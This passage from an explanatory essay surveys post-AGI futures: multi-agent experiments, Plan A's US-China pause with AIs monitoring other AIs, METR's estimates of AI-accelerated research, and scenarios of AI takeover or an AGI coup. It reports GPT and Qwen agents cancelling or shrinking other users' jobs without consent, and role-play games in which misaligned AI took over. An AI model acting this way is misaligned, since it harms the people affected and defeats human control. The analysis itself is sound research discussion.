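| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| A queue for software fixes before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a booking. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents. The user's agent had nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that completed the order had often not yet read the message. When the researchers prevented agents from checking out with unread messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when they only ran them again.

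Larger groups did badly partly because many agents did nothing. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher overall, so a good total score can hide unfair treatment.

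The study offers little evidence on whether a society would be better off under one ruler, because the single agent, unlike a president or chief executive, had access to everyone's requests and no interests of its own. The separate agents also lacked the prices, reputations and courts that people use to divide scarce things. The fixes are more encouraging for a multipolar world, because simple rules or a team leader often helped the separate agents outperform the single one. But the researchers could give every agent the same instructions, while rival powers would have to agree on the rules. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that systems that arise on their own may have no team leader.

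Having many AIs does not guarantee much variety. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol averaged 6.00 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers helped the agents make different choices, so fewer got in one another's way. This did not help groups running another model, Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time. A world run by a billion copies of one model might therefore have few independent judgements.

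### Does the balance last?

A multipolar world could eventually give way to a single winner. Large human organisations eventually slow down, because officials pursue their own aims and messages take time. According to ChainCatcher, Buterin similarly thinks that distance and the difficulty of coordinating many people used to limit concentrations of power but no longer do. Millidge expects AIs to coordinate even more easily, since copies of one AI might share the same goals and communicate extremely fast. The largest power might then keep growing faster than its rivals.

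Weaker powers can join forces against a stronger one. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which human players usually ally against whoever is winning and often end up in two evenly matched alliances. A leader that could beat any one rival might still lose to several at once, so the balance could last a long time. The comparison is limited because real governments bargain more slowly than players and care about more than winning. Two evenly matched alliances may also fight, although mutual threats of sabotage might deter them.

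The powers might merge or make a deal instead. Millidge suggests that AIs could agree to divide future resources according to their strength to avoid a war. People would benefit only if at least one party to the deal cared about them. In Kokotajlo's reading of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs hold so much of the world's power that a deal between them excludes everyone else. Even without such a deal, people might lose control of the AIs on their own side. ForkLog reports that Buterin called the idea of superintelligent AI submitting to humans an "incredibly unstable balance".

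Expansion into space could make the division of power permanent. Millidge thinks an AI that had enough time to establish itself in a distant region would be very hard to dislodge. If several powers expanded at once, many of them might survive as long as civilisation does. But if one power could stop the others from launching probes, it would end up with nearly everything, even if its rivals survived on Earth.

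Kokotajlo would rather have governments manage AI together, through a body that would be a single power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another commenter objects that each of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that the United States and China are racing each other. Without a veto, the body would be much closer to a single power.

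## A very good future for nearly everyone

The best-known hopeful forecast from the head of an AI company is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagines AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, most cancer would disappear, and people might live twice as long. He thinks this would still take years because cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time. For poor countries, his most hopeful scenario is economic growth of 20% a year, which would multiply their output about sixfold in a decade.

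Amodei sees no reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get well ahead in AI, keep the best chips from its rivals, and share the benefits with countries that join. Several governments would hold power inside the coalition, but to countries outside it, this would look a lot like rule by one power. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is mostly about dangers, including the danger that AI companies themselves might seize power. In September 2026 he favoured joint oversight by elected governments, which would check companies like his own.

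Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a later stage than Amodei's forecast. Bostrom assumes that technology is as advanced as it can be and that people have solved the problems of safety and government, then asks what they would do all day. Losing jobs is the easier problem, since people could still exercise, study and raise children. The harder problem is that in such a world their efforts would no longer be needed for anything. A pill could keep them fit, a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains, and a robot might be a more patient parent.

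Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences of art and nature, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves goals, as a golfer does by agreeing not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes might survive without anyone having to invent them, because a friend may want a visit from you and not from a better machine. All this depends on the assumption that someone has already solved the political problem, and Bostrom doesn't try to say who.

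Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes how society works in two utopias. In the libertarian one, humans and superintelligent machines live side by side because everyone respects property rights, and people grow rich by selling or renting land to the machines. This requires the machines to keep respecting the property of much weaker humans. In the egalitarian one, there is no private property, everyone receives a guaranteed income, and robots use freely shared designs to make what people need. It has no superintelligence and could end as soon as somebody builds one.

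A more recent survey, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, describes a liberal version in which communities live by different values and anyone may leave, so people aren't trapped in somebody else's utopia. But someone has to enforce the right to leave against even the strongest community, and nobody can leave the enforcer's reach. The survey also finds that most hopeful writing leaves out the dangerous period when AI is already doing AI research and nobody has settled who will hold power.

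### The agreement in Plan A

The most detailed attempt to fill that gap is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. In this story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

The agreement has four principles. Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions to gain time, so that AI improves at something like its past pace. AI developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but keep customers' conversations private. Companies in many countries are free to catch up with the leaders. If the agreement breaks down, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since signing it, so that a new race would be no faster than the one they stopped.

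The two governments don't have to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to its data centre. According to Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, the planners think governments could also find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. Each side could then inspect the other's sites. The planners calculate that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage from them. China has a reason to sign because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie than a loss.

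The planners estimate that the first monitoring devices would cost less than $10 billion and that later ones would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a data centre. To make each side's threat to destroy the other's data centres believable, the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival's troops could reach them without starting a world war. Each side could also switch off the other's chips remotely.

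Alexander argues against waiting longer than a decade or two, partly because arms treaties tend to collapse. The last one limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Another reason is that better chips and algorithms would make it possible to train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

### The pause and the dividend

The governments let AI improve until, in the mid-2030s, it is about as good as the best human experts at nearly everything, and then pause its development. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says AIs at this level would be useful enough to transform the economy, but people could probably keep them under control. The AIs work in guarded data centres while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Billions of copies do alignment research, and if they don't succeed,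 the pause can continue indefinitely.

Life during the pause would still change faster than at any time in history. The American economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and the governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest live on the citizens' dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, but output can only quadruple in that time if it at most doubles each year. Either the dividend must take a much larger share of output, or the price adjustment must account for much of the rise. Americans receive more than foreigners, which Kokotajlo considers likely but not ideal.

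The plan relies on many human powers until about 2040, when people hand some of their control to AI. If researchers are very sure the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch an attack on a whim. Elected and unelected leaders still set ordinary policy. The AIs then build superintelligence, though Alexander says they should wait until 2100 if they need that long to make it safe.

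The planners give a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. If it does, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable under a well-run Plan A, but he does not expect people to solve it in time.

Kokotajlo's team has tested these ideas in about a hundred role-playing exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the two countries already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. That is weak evidence for the plan, since the organisers assumed the hardest political step. In one failed game, the governments restricted computing power without requiring open research. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration ended the restrictions,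 and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI, especially in the first years, when they have little experience. The next most likely is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

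### Would the deal hold?

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates why he thinks the world could end up worse off if the deal collapses than if it had never signed. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. This matters a great deal to someone who thinks a chip shortage would otherwise have kept progress slow, but hardly at all to someone who already expects extinction.

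Destroying the data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. The United States doesn't attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, if the United States cheated, China might leave American data centres alone to protect its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs destroy these targets without waiting for a human decision, which would mean trusting AI with military force years before the plan's handover.

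Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly instead. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. Kokotajlo accepts that such concerns are real, but thinks making today's kind of AI larger is safer than inventing new kinds, which might break the methods that keep AI under control. Davidson also worries that the plan would cut America's lead over China in computing power from about tenfold to less than twofold. He is still sympathetic to the plan overall and thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

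Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other criticisms. Some people doubt that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, or that China would sign an agreement that kept it behind. Mowshowitz answers that political opinion can change quickly in a crisis, as it did during Covid. His answer is a good reason not to call the plan impossible, but a crisis could just as easily push the two countries into a faster race.

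The writer Ramez Naam calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism and thinks its restrictions violate the spirit of the constitutional rights to free speech and privacy. Kokotajlo replies that there would be no global regulator, and that a dictator is much more likely to emerge if one leader gets superintelligence long before anyone else. Both dangers are real, but the new powers governments get from inspecting every large data centre are small compared with the power of one person who controls many superintelligent AIs.

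Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would turn up enough warning signs to convince leaders to shut down AI development altogether. Kokotajlo objects to a shutdown mainly because he thinks it would not last, though he says he might support one if he were convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades.

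The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, the plan would require large sacrifices to prevent something that would never have happened. Buterin doesn't know which side is right, and suggests the two sides agree in advance on signs that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour the agreement, because people have often ignored warning signs they once considered obvious.

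Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, finds it hard to tell which parts its writers want and which they included for realism. He would also prefer a slower handover. Kokotajlo says readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them. He has changed his mind about one step and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same.

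### Surviving and flourishing

Even if Plan A worked perfectly, people could end up rich and safe in a world far worse than it might have been. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this kind of loss deserves about as much attention as extinction. He measures the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

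MacAskill estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of surviving this century by how good the future would be if we survive, which he calls flourishing. Surviving means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything else this century that would destroy nearly all value. Flourishing is measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future, defined as one so good that only one in ten thousand possible futures would be better. His own estimates are close to an 80% chance of surviving and a future 10% as good as it could be, which gives a total of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the total to 0.10, while making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of surviving, would raise it to 0.80.

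| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The first two rows are MacAskill's examples. In the first, making the future perfect would do 36 times as much good as making survival certain, and raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of extinction. For someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would already be nearly as good as possible, as in the last row, survival is the bigger problem. The argument therefore depends on whether a comfortable future would fall far short of the best possible one.

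### Why a comfortable future might fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that only a narrow range of futures are near-best, meaning they have at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and that such a future would be hard to reach. People in earlier societies often failed to recognise moral catastrophes around them, such as slavery. A rich future society could make the same mistake, for example by creating vast numbers of digital minds that suffer or have no rights.

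One serious mistake could remove most of the future's value if that value is a product of many factors. Suppose ten things matter, including how people treat digital minds and what they do with the resources of space, and a future scores 90% on nine of them and 5% on the tenth. Its overall score is over 80% if we average the ten scores but less than 2% if we multiply them. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, because a huge civilisation has little value if nobody in it is conscious, however well it does otherwise. It makes less sense for others, because a world with poor art and excellent medicine seems far from worthless.

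Much also depends on whether more resources keep adding value. On some moral views, twice as many happy lives are twice as good. On those views, a wonderful society that stayed near the Sun would miss almost all the value it could have had, because nearly all reachable resources are in other star systems. On other views, value levels off, and a few billion excellent lives might be nearly as good as any larger number. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views that make a near-best future hard to reach "fussy" and the others "easygoing". An easygoing view could lead someone to the last row of the table.

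### Agreement and trade

A small target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, future people might work out what is good, with AI's help, and try to bring it about.

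Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that nearly everyone will recognize what would be best and pursue it. People would have to agree on what is best, be right about it and care enough to act, and they could fail at any of these. Powerful people might use AI to defend what they already believe, or they might understand what would be best and still prefer something else.

They think it more likely that only some people will aim at what is good, and that those people will get much of it through trade. For example, two groups might each own half of all the galaxies people could reach, including half of the nearest 1%. One wants to live as it always has and cares only about that nearest 1%. The other wants as many good lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are. If the first group trades its distant galaxies for the second group's nearby ones, it gets everything it wanted and the second group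 gets 99% of the total. Without the trade, each would have had half of what it cared about.

Trade works much less well if both groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, or if the people who care about doing good own almost nothing. Trade can also make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that some people could threaten to create something others consider terrible, such as suffering minds, unless the others meet their demands. Preventing such threats would take laws that even the strongest powers had to obey. A single ruler could ban them, but would have no need to trade with anyone.

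### Doubts about the scale

A future that scores 10% may not be bad. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's, and that all the joy in it would be real. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably be satisfied with such a world. MacAskill agrees that special obligations to people living today favour work on survival.

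*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* extends the multiplication to hundreds of factors, in which case an average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. A hundred factors that each score 63% would produce that number. Improving the future would then seem astronomically more important than surviving, even if the chance of success were tiny, and the piece argues that MacAskill understates this implication. The result could equally be a reason to distrust the model, because small changes in the number of factors would change which problem matters more, and nobody knows how to count them.

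MacAskill himself thinks the strongest objection is that people may not be able to do much about flourishing. People trying to prevent extinction can work on vaccines or AI safety, but it is harder to know what would improve a civilisation thousands of years from now. He also thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he advises against choosing one today. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state of society with little risk of catastrophe, many moral views and time to think before making permanent decisions. The pause in Plan A has some of these features, but an economy that doubles every year and a handover to AI in 2040 would leave people little time to think.

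## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

People who expect one power to rule usually think that a small lead in AI can grow into a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect many powers, or many rival owners, usually think that competitors will keep catching up. Amadori and colleagues break the case for dominance into steps. First, AI takes over most AI research, which makes progress much faster. The leader has the best AI for that research, so its lead grows. It then turns the lead into overwhelming military or economic power, and its rivals fail to stop it in time.

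All four steps have to succeed. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding, given the ones before it, the chance of dominance would be about 41%. To reach Torges's estimate of about 70% that some country gains such an advantage, each step would need a chance of about 91%, unless there is another route to the same result.

### What three months are worth

METR tracks AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time had been around seven months between 2019 and 2025.

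A rival three months behind on the same path would have a time horizon of about 15 hours. The faster AI improves, the bigger the gap that three months produces:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | About 90 times |

In every row, the rival still reaches the leader's present level three months later. If progress then hits a limit, the rival catches up. The lead lasts only if the leader does something within those three months that the rival cannot undo, or if the leader's AI speeds up its research enough to widen the lead to six months and then twelve.

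A factor of 90 also does not mean 90 times as much power. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. A small improvement might be enough to find the one flaw in a rival's military command network, while a huge one might change little if the rival still has nuclear missiles on submarines that nobody can find.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

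The first step in the argument has the best evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why this step could matter so much. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total thinking grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are of similar size, total research effort would start growing at something like AI's rate.

METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data to find out how far this had gone. Its best guess was that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to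 train models, had not caused the speed-up. It credited Anthropic's use of its own AI with about 80% of it, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures came from interviews and informal polls, and people may be bad at judging how long a task would have taken them without AI. But both numbers could be roughly right. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding speeds up research less than one might expect, because other steps become the bottleneck, though some colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding would only double the pace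 of research.

AI is also weaker at deciding what to do than at doing it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could keep improving itself.

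By the companies' own figures, AI's contribution to their research is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's estimate, by contrast, is that models succeed half the time on tasks of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this kind of gap arises because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and finds that the gap is growing.

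METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. So there is good reason to believe that AI speeds up AI research, but much less evidence about how far the speedup will continue. Progress would have to be about eight times faster than METR's current trend for capability to double every two weeks.

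### Whether the leader pulls away

So far, the leading companies have stayed close in capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and some months behind.

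In an old pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The tie between the leading companies counts against the idea that one of them is already too far ahead for the others to catch. Two or three companies could still pull ahead of everyone else together, which would be very different from rule by one.

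The real gap may also differ from the gap between public models. According to Rodriguez, METR's data included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. OpenAI has unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell from the products on sale who is ahead or by how much.

Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this secrecy to grow. The paper reports in one place that 17 of 25 expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and in another, which counts only clear answers, that half of 20 did. The most common reason was that releasing a model helps competitors. The next most common was that computing power is scarce, and a company may gain more by using it for research than for serving customers. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.

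Other interviewees thought companies could not afford to hold models back, because they need revenue to raise the next $20 billion and a competitor might release an equally good model anyway. Three expected secrets to get out through departing staff, spying or independent discovery. Anthropic seems to take that risk seriously. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details might give others "a road map" for going faster. If so, part of the lead is knowledge that rivals could copy.

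Copying the leader might get harder later. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong post, argues that when AIs do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so rivals will have nobody to bribe or hire away. It might be easier to keep AIs from leaking secrets than a whole industry of people. The argument is plausible for research methods but less so for finished products, since rivals can buy a robot and take it apart.

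Rivals also need chips. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether a country could get most of AI's benefits by closely following the leader, or whether a shortage of computing power would keep it behind. The chip supply also limits the leader, because no single country makes everything needed for advanced chips. The United States therefore cannot deny them to China without help from allies such as Japan and South Korea.

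### Turning better AI into military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and far superhuman AI. He expects such a lead to overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find hidden launchers, hackers could disable the systems that control them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

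To subdue a nuclear-armed rival by force, a leader in AI would have to stop almost every warhead. If the rival could still launch 200 warheads and the leader's defences had a 99% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 13%. With 99.9% reliability, that chance would rise to about 82%. A cyberattack that stopped every launch at once would avoid this problem, but the leader could not rehearse it on the real system and could lose several cities if it failed.

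Weapons also take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Hacking is mostly computer science, while missile defence needs factories and test flights. A company or country could therefore be far ahead in cyberattacks for some time before it could safely threaten a nuclear power. If its lead is only three months, rivals may catch up before its interceptors are ready.

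The leader might not need to attack. Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI. China would have to trust that promise for as long as the United States kept its lead.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant without threatening anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that both grow by 3% a year keep the same relative size. But with advanced technology, an economy might be able to turn its output into AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. Growth would then keep speeding up, and a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

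Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose a leader starts with 60% of world output and grows by 3.3% a year, while everyone else trades as a single bloc with the other 40%. The equation then gives:

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Rest of the world's growth rate | Leader's share of output |
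|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 10% | 4% | 71% |
| 29 | 100% | 6% | 94% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 30, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. Under the equation, a leader that starts with less than half of world output also loses ground, because the others can trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output, or more than half together with its allies. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

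Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines all countries losing two thirds of their output if trade suddenly stopped. The leader would still have the largest share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It might also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

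Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell to foreigners. Germany, for example, has factories and skilled workers, and a superintelligent AI could tell those workers how to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. To stay ahead, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, which would go against the wishes of its own companies and often hurt friendly democracies.

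Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. A small group that had taken over its own country could do this, since nobody could overrule it. But Davidson finds such an effort most likely if a group of allies extended the present limits on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. The alliance would still contain many governments, unless one of them went on to outgrow the others in the same way. Among 100 equal economies, for example, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this.

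A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed the rest of the solar system while it had 90% of world output could keep its position even after others copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim nearly all of these resources or only about 60% of them.

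Davidson thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. If it acquired $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. He originally expected an initial doubling time of about a year, which would give rivals and governments much longer to react. He later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

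### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the only nation with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so the comparison gives less support to the idea that a lone leader would dominate than it seems to. But if governments believe a rival could gain that kind of advantage, they have a strong reason to stop it before it develops superintelligence. According to the paper, they would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and would bomb data centres if necessary.

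The threat would deter a bid for dominance only if governments could see how close a rival was to achieving it, and they might not be able to. According to KSL, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and concluded that the report understated how much progress was accelerating. METR had access to internal data, which a foreign government would have to steal. A government might also mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly.

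Sabotage is harder to time when AI improves quickly. If AI takes a year to go from human level to far beyond it, a government has time to gather evidence, issue a warning and act, but if it takes two weeks, the government may have to strike on suspicion or not at all. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful in a slow race, where dominance was already less likely. Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly if the rival has copies of its model in several places.

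*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the contest between the United States and China. When the game is played only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, which suggests that the threat of sabotage alone may not keep the peace. When Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment, cooperation to limit the spread of AI becomes possible.

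In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, so that falling behind for a while would not be a disaster. If both countries did this, each would have less to fear from the other's lead. But a resilient AI industry is harder to sabotage, so a country that did pull far ahead would be harder to stop. Whether resilience or vulnerability is safer depends largely on whether such a lead is possible.

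Believing that a lead in AI will bring lasting dominance can be dangerous even if the belief is false. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith report on exercises they ran in which participants advised the US government after an AI breakthrough. Participants who thought being first would give a country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Sarah Kreps argues more hopefully, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. That might happen if the race showed both sides that leads do not last.

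### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people and wrote eight scenarios about the development of human-level AI. Four scenarios have one actor in the lead and four have several actors racing closely, with the same four outcomes in each set. They chose the scenarios for their impact and did not try to pick the most likely ones.

| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
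|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | A coalition of democracies leads | The New '90s, with American leadership |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage, with Chinese dominance |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle, with a treaty | Mushroom Cloud Computing, with a war |

Centralisation raises the stakes but does not determine who wins. When several actors race closely, the bad outcome for the United States is rough equality with China, and both sides deploy drones and other autonomous weapons around Taiwan. When one actor leads, the bad outcome is Chinese dominance. A halt to AI development ends in war in the centralised version. In the decentralised version, an accident frightens countries into signing a treaty that the United States and China both evade.

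Even the coalition scenario assumes that the democracies work together on chip exports, that AI does not favour attack over defence, and that technical leadership brings geopolitical power. Pavel and colleagues do not claim to know whether the last assumption is true.

The cost of building AI accounts for much of the difference between scenarios. In Cold War 2, the cost stays so high that only large companies and states can compete. In the Wild Frontier, the cost falls, export controls fail, and criminals and political radicals get systems as good as a government's. A government that hopes to dominate through AI therefore needs AI to remain expensive to build, but its own researchers and the AIs that help them keep finding ways to make it cheaper.

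## Whether outcomes gather at two extremes

Many people expect AI to lead to either catastrophe or something close to utopia, no matter who builds it first. Lovre's *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* summarizes a common version of this view, in which someone soon builds an extremely powerful AI. If researchers have solved alignment by then, life becomes nearly perfect; otherwise, everyone dies. This forecast is bimodal, with one peak near no value and another near the best possible value.

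Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, gives a precise version of this claim, which it calls Dichotomy. It defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Dichotomy holds that this value has a substantial chance of being near zero, a substantial chance of being very high and little chance of being anything else. It also holds that people can't change this two-peaked distribution except by moving probability from the low peak to the high one.

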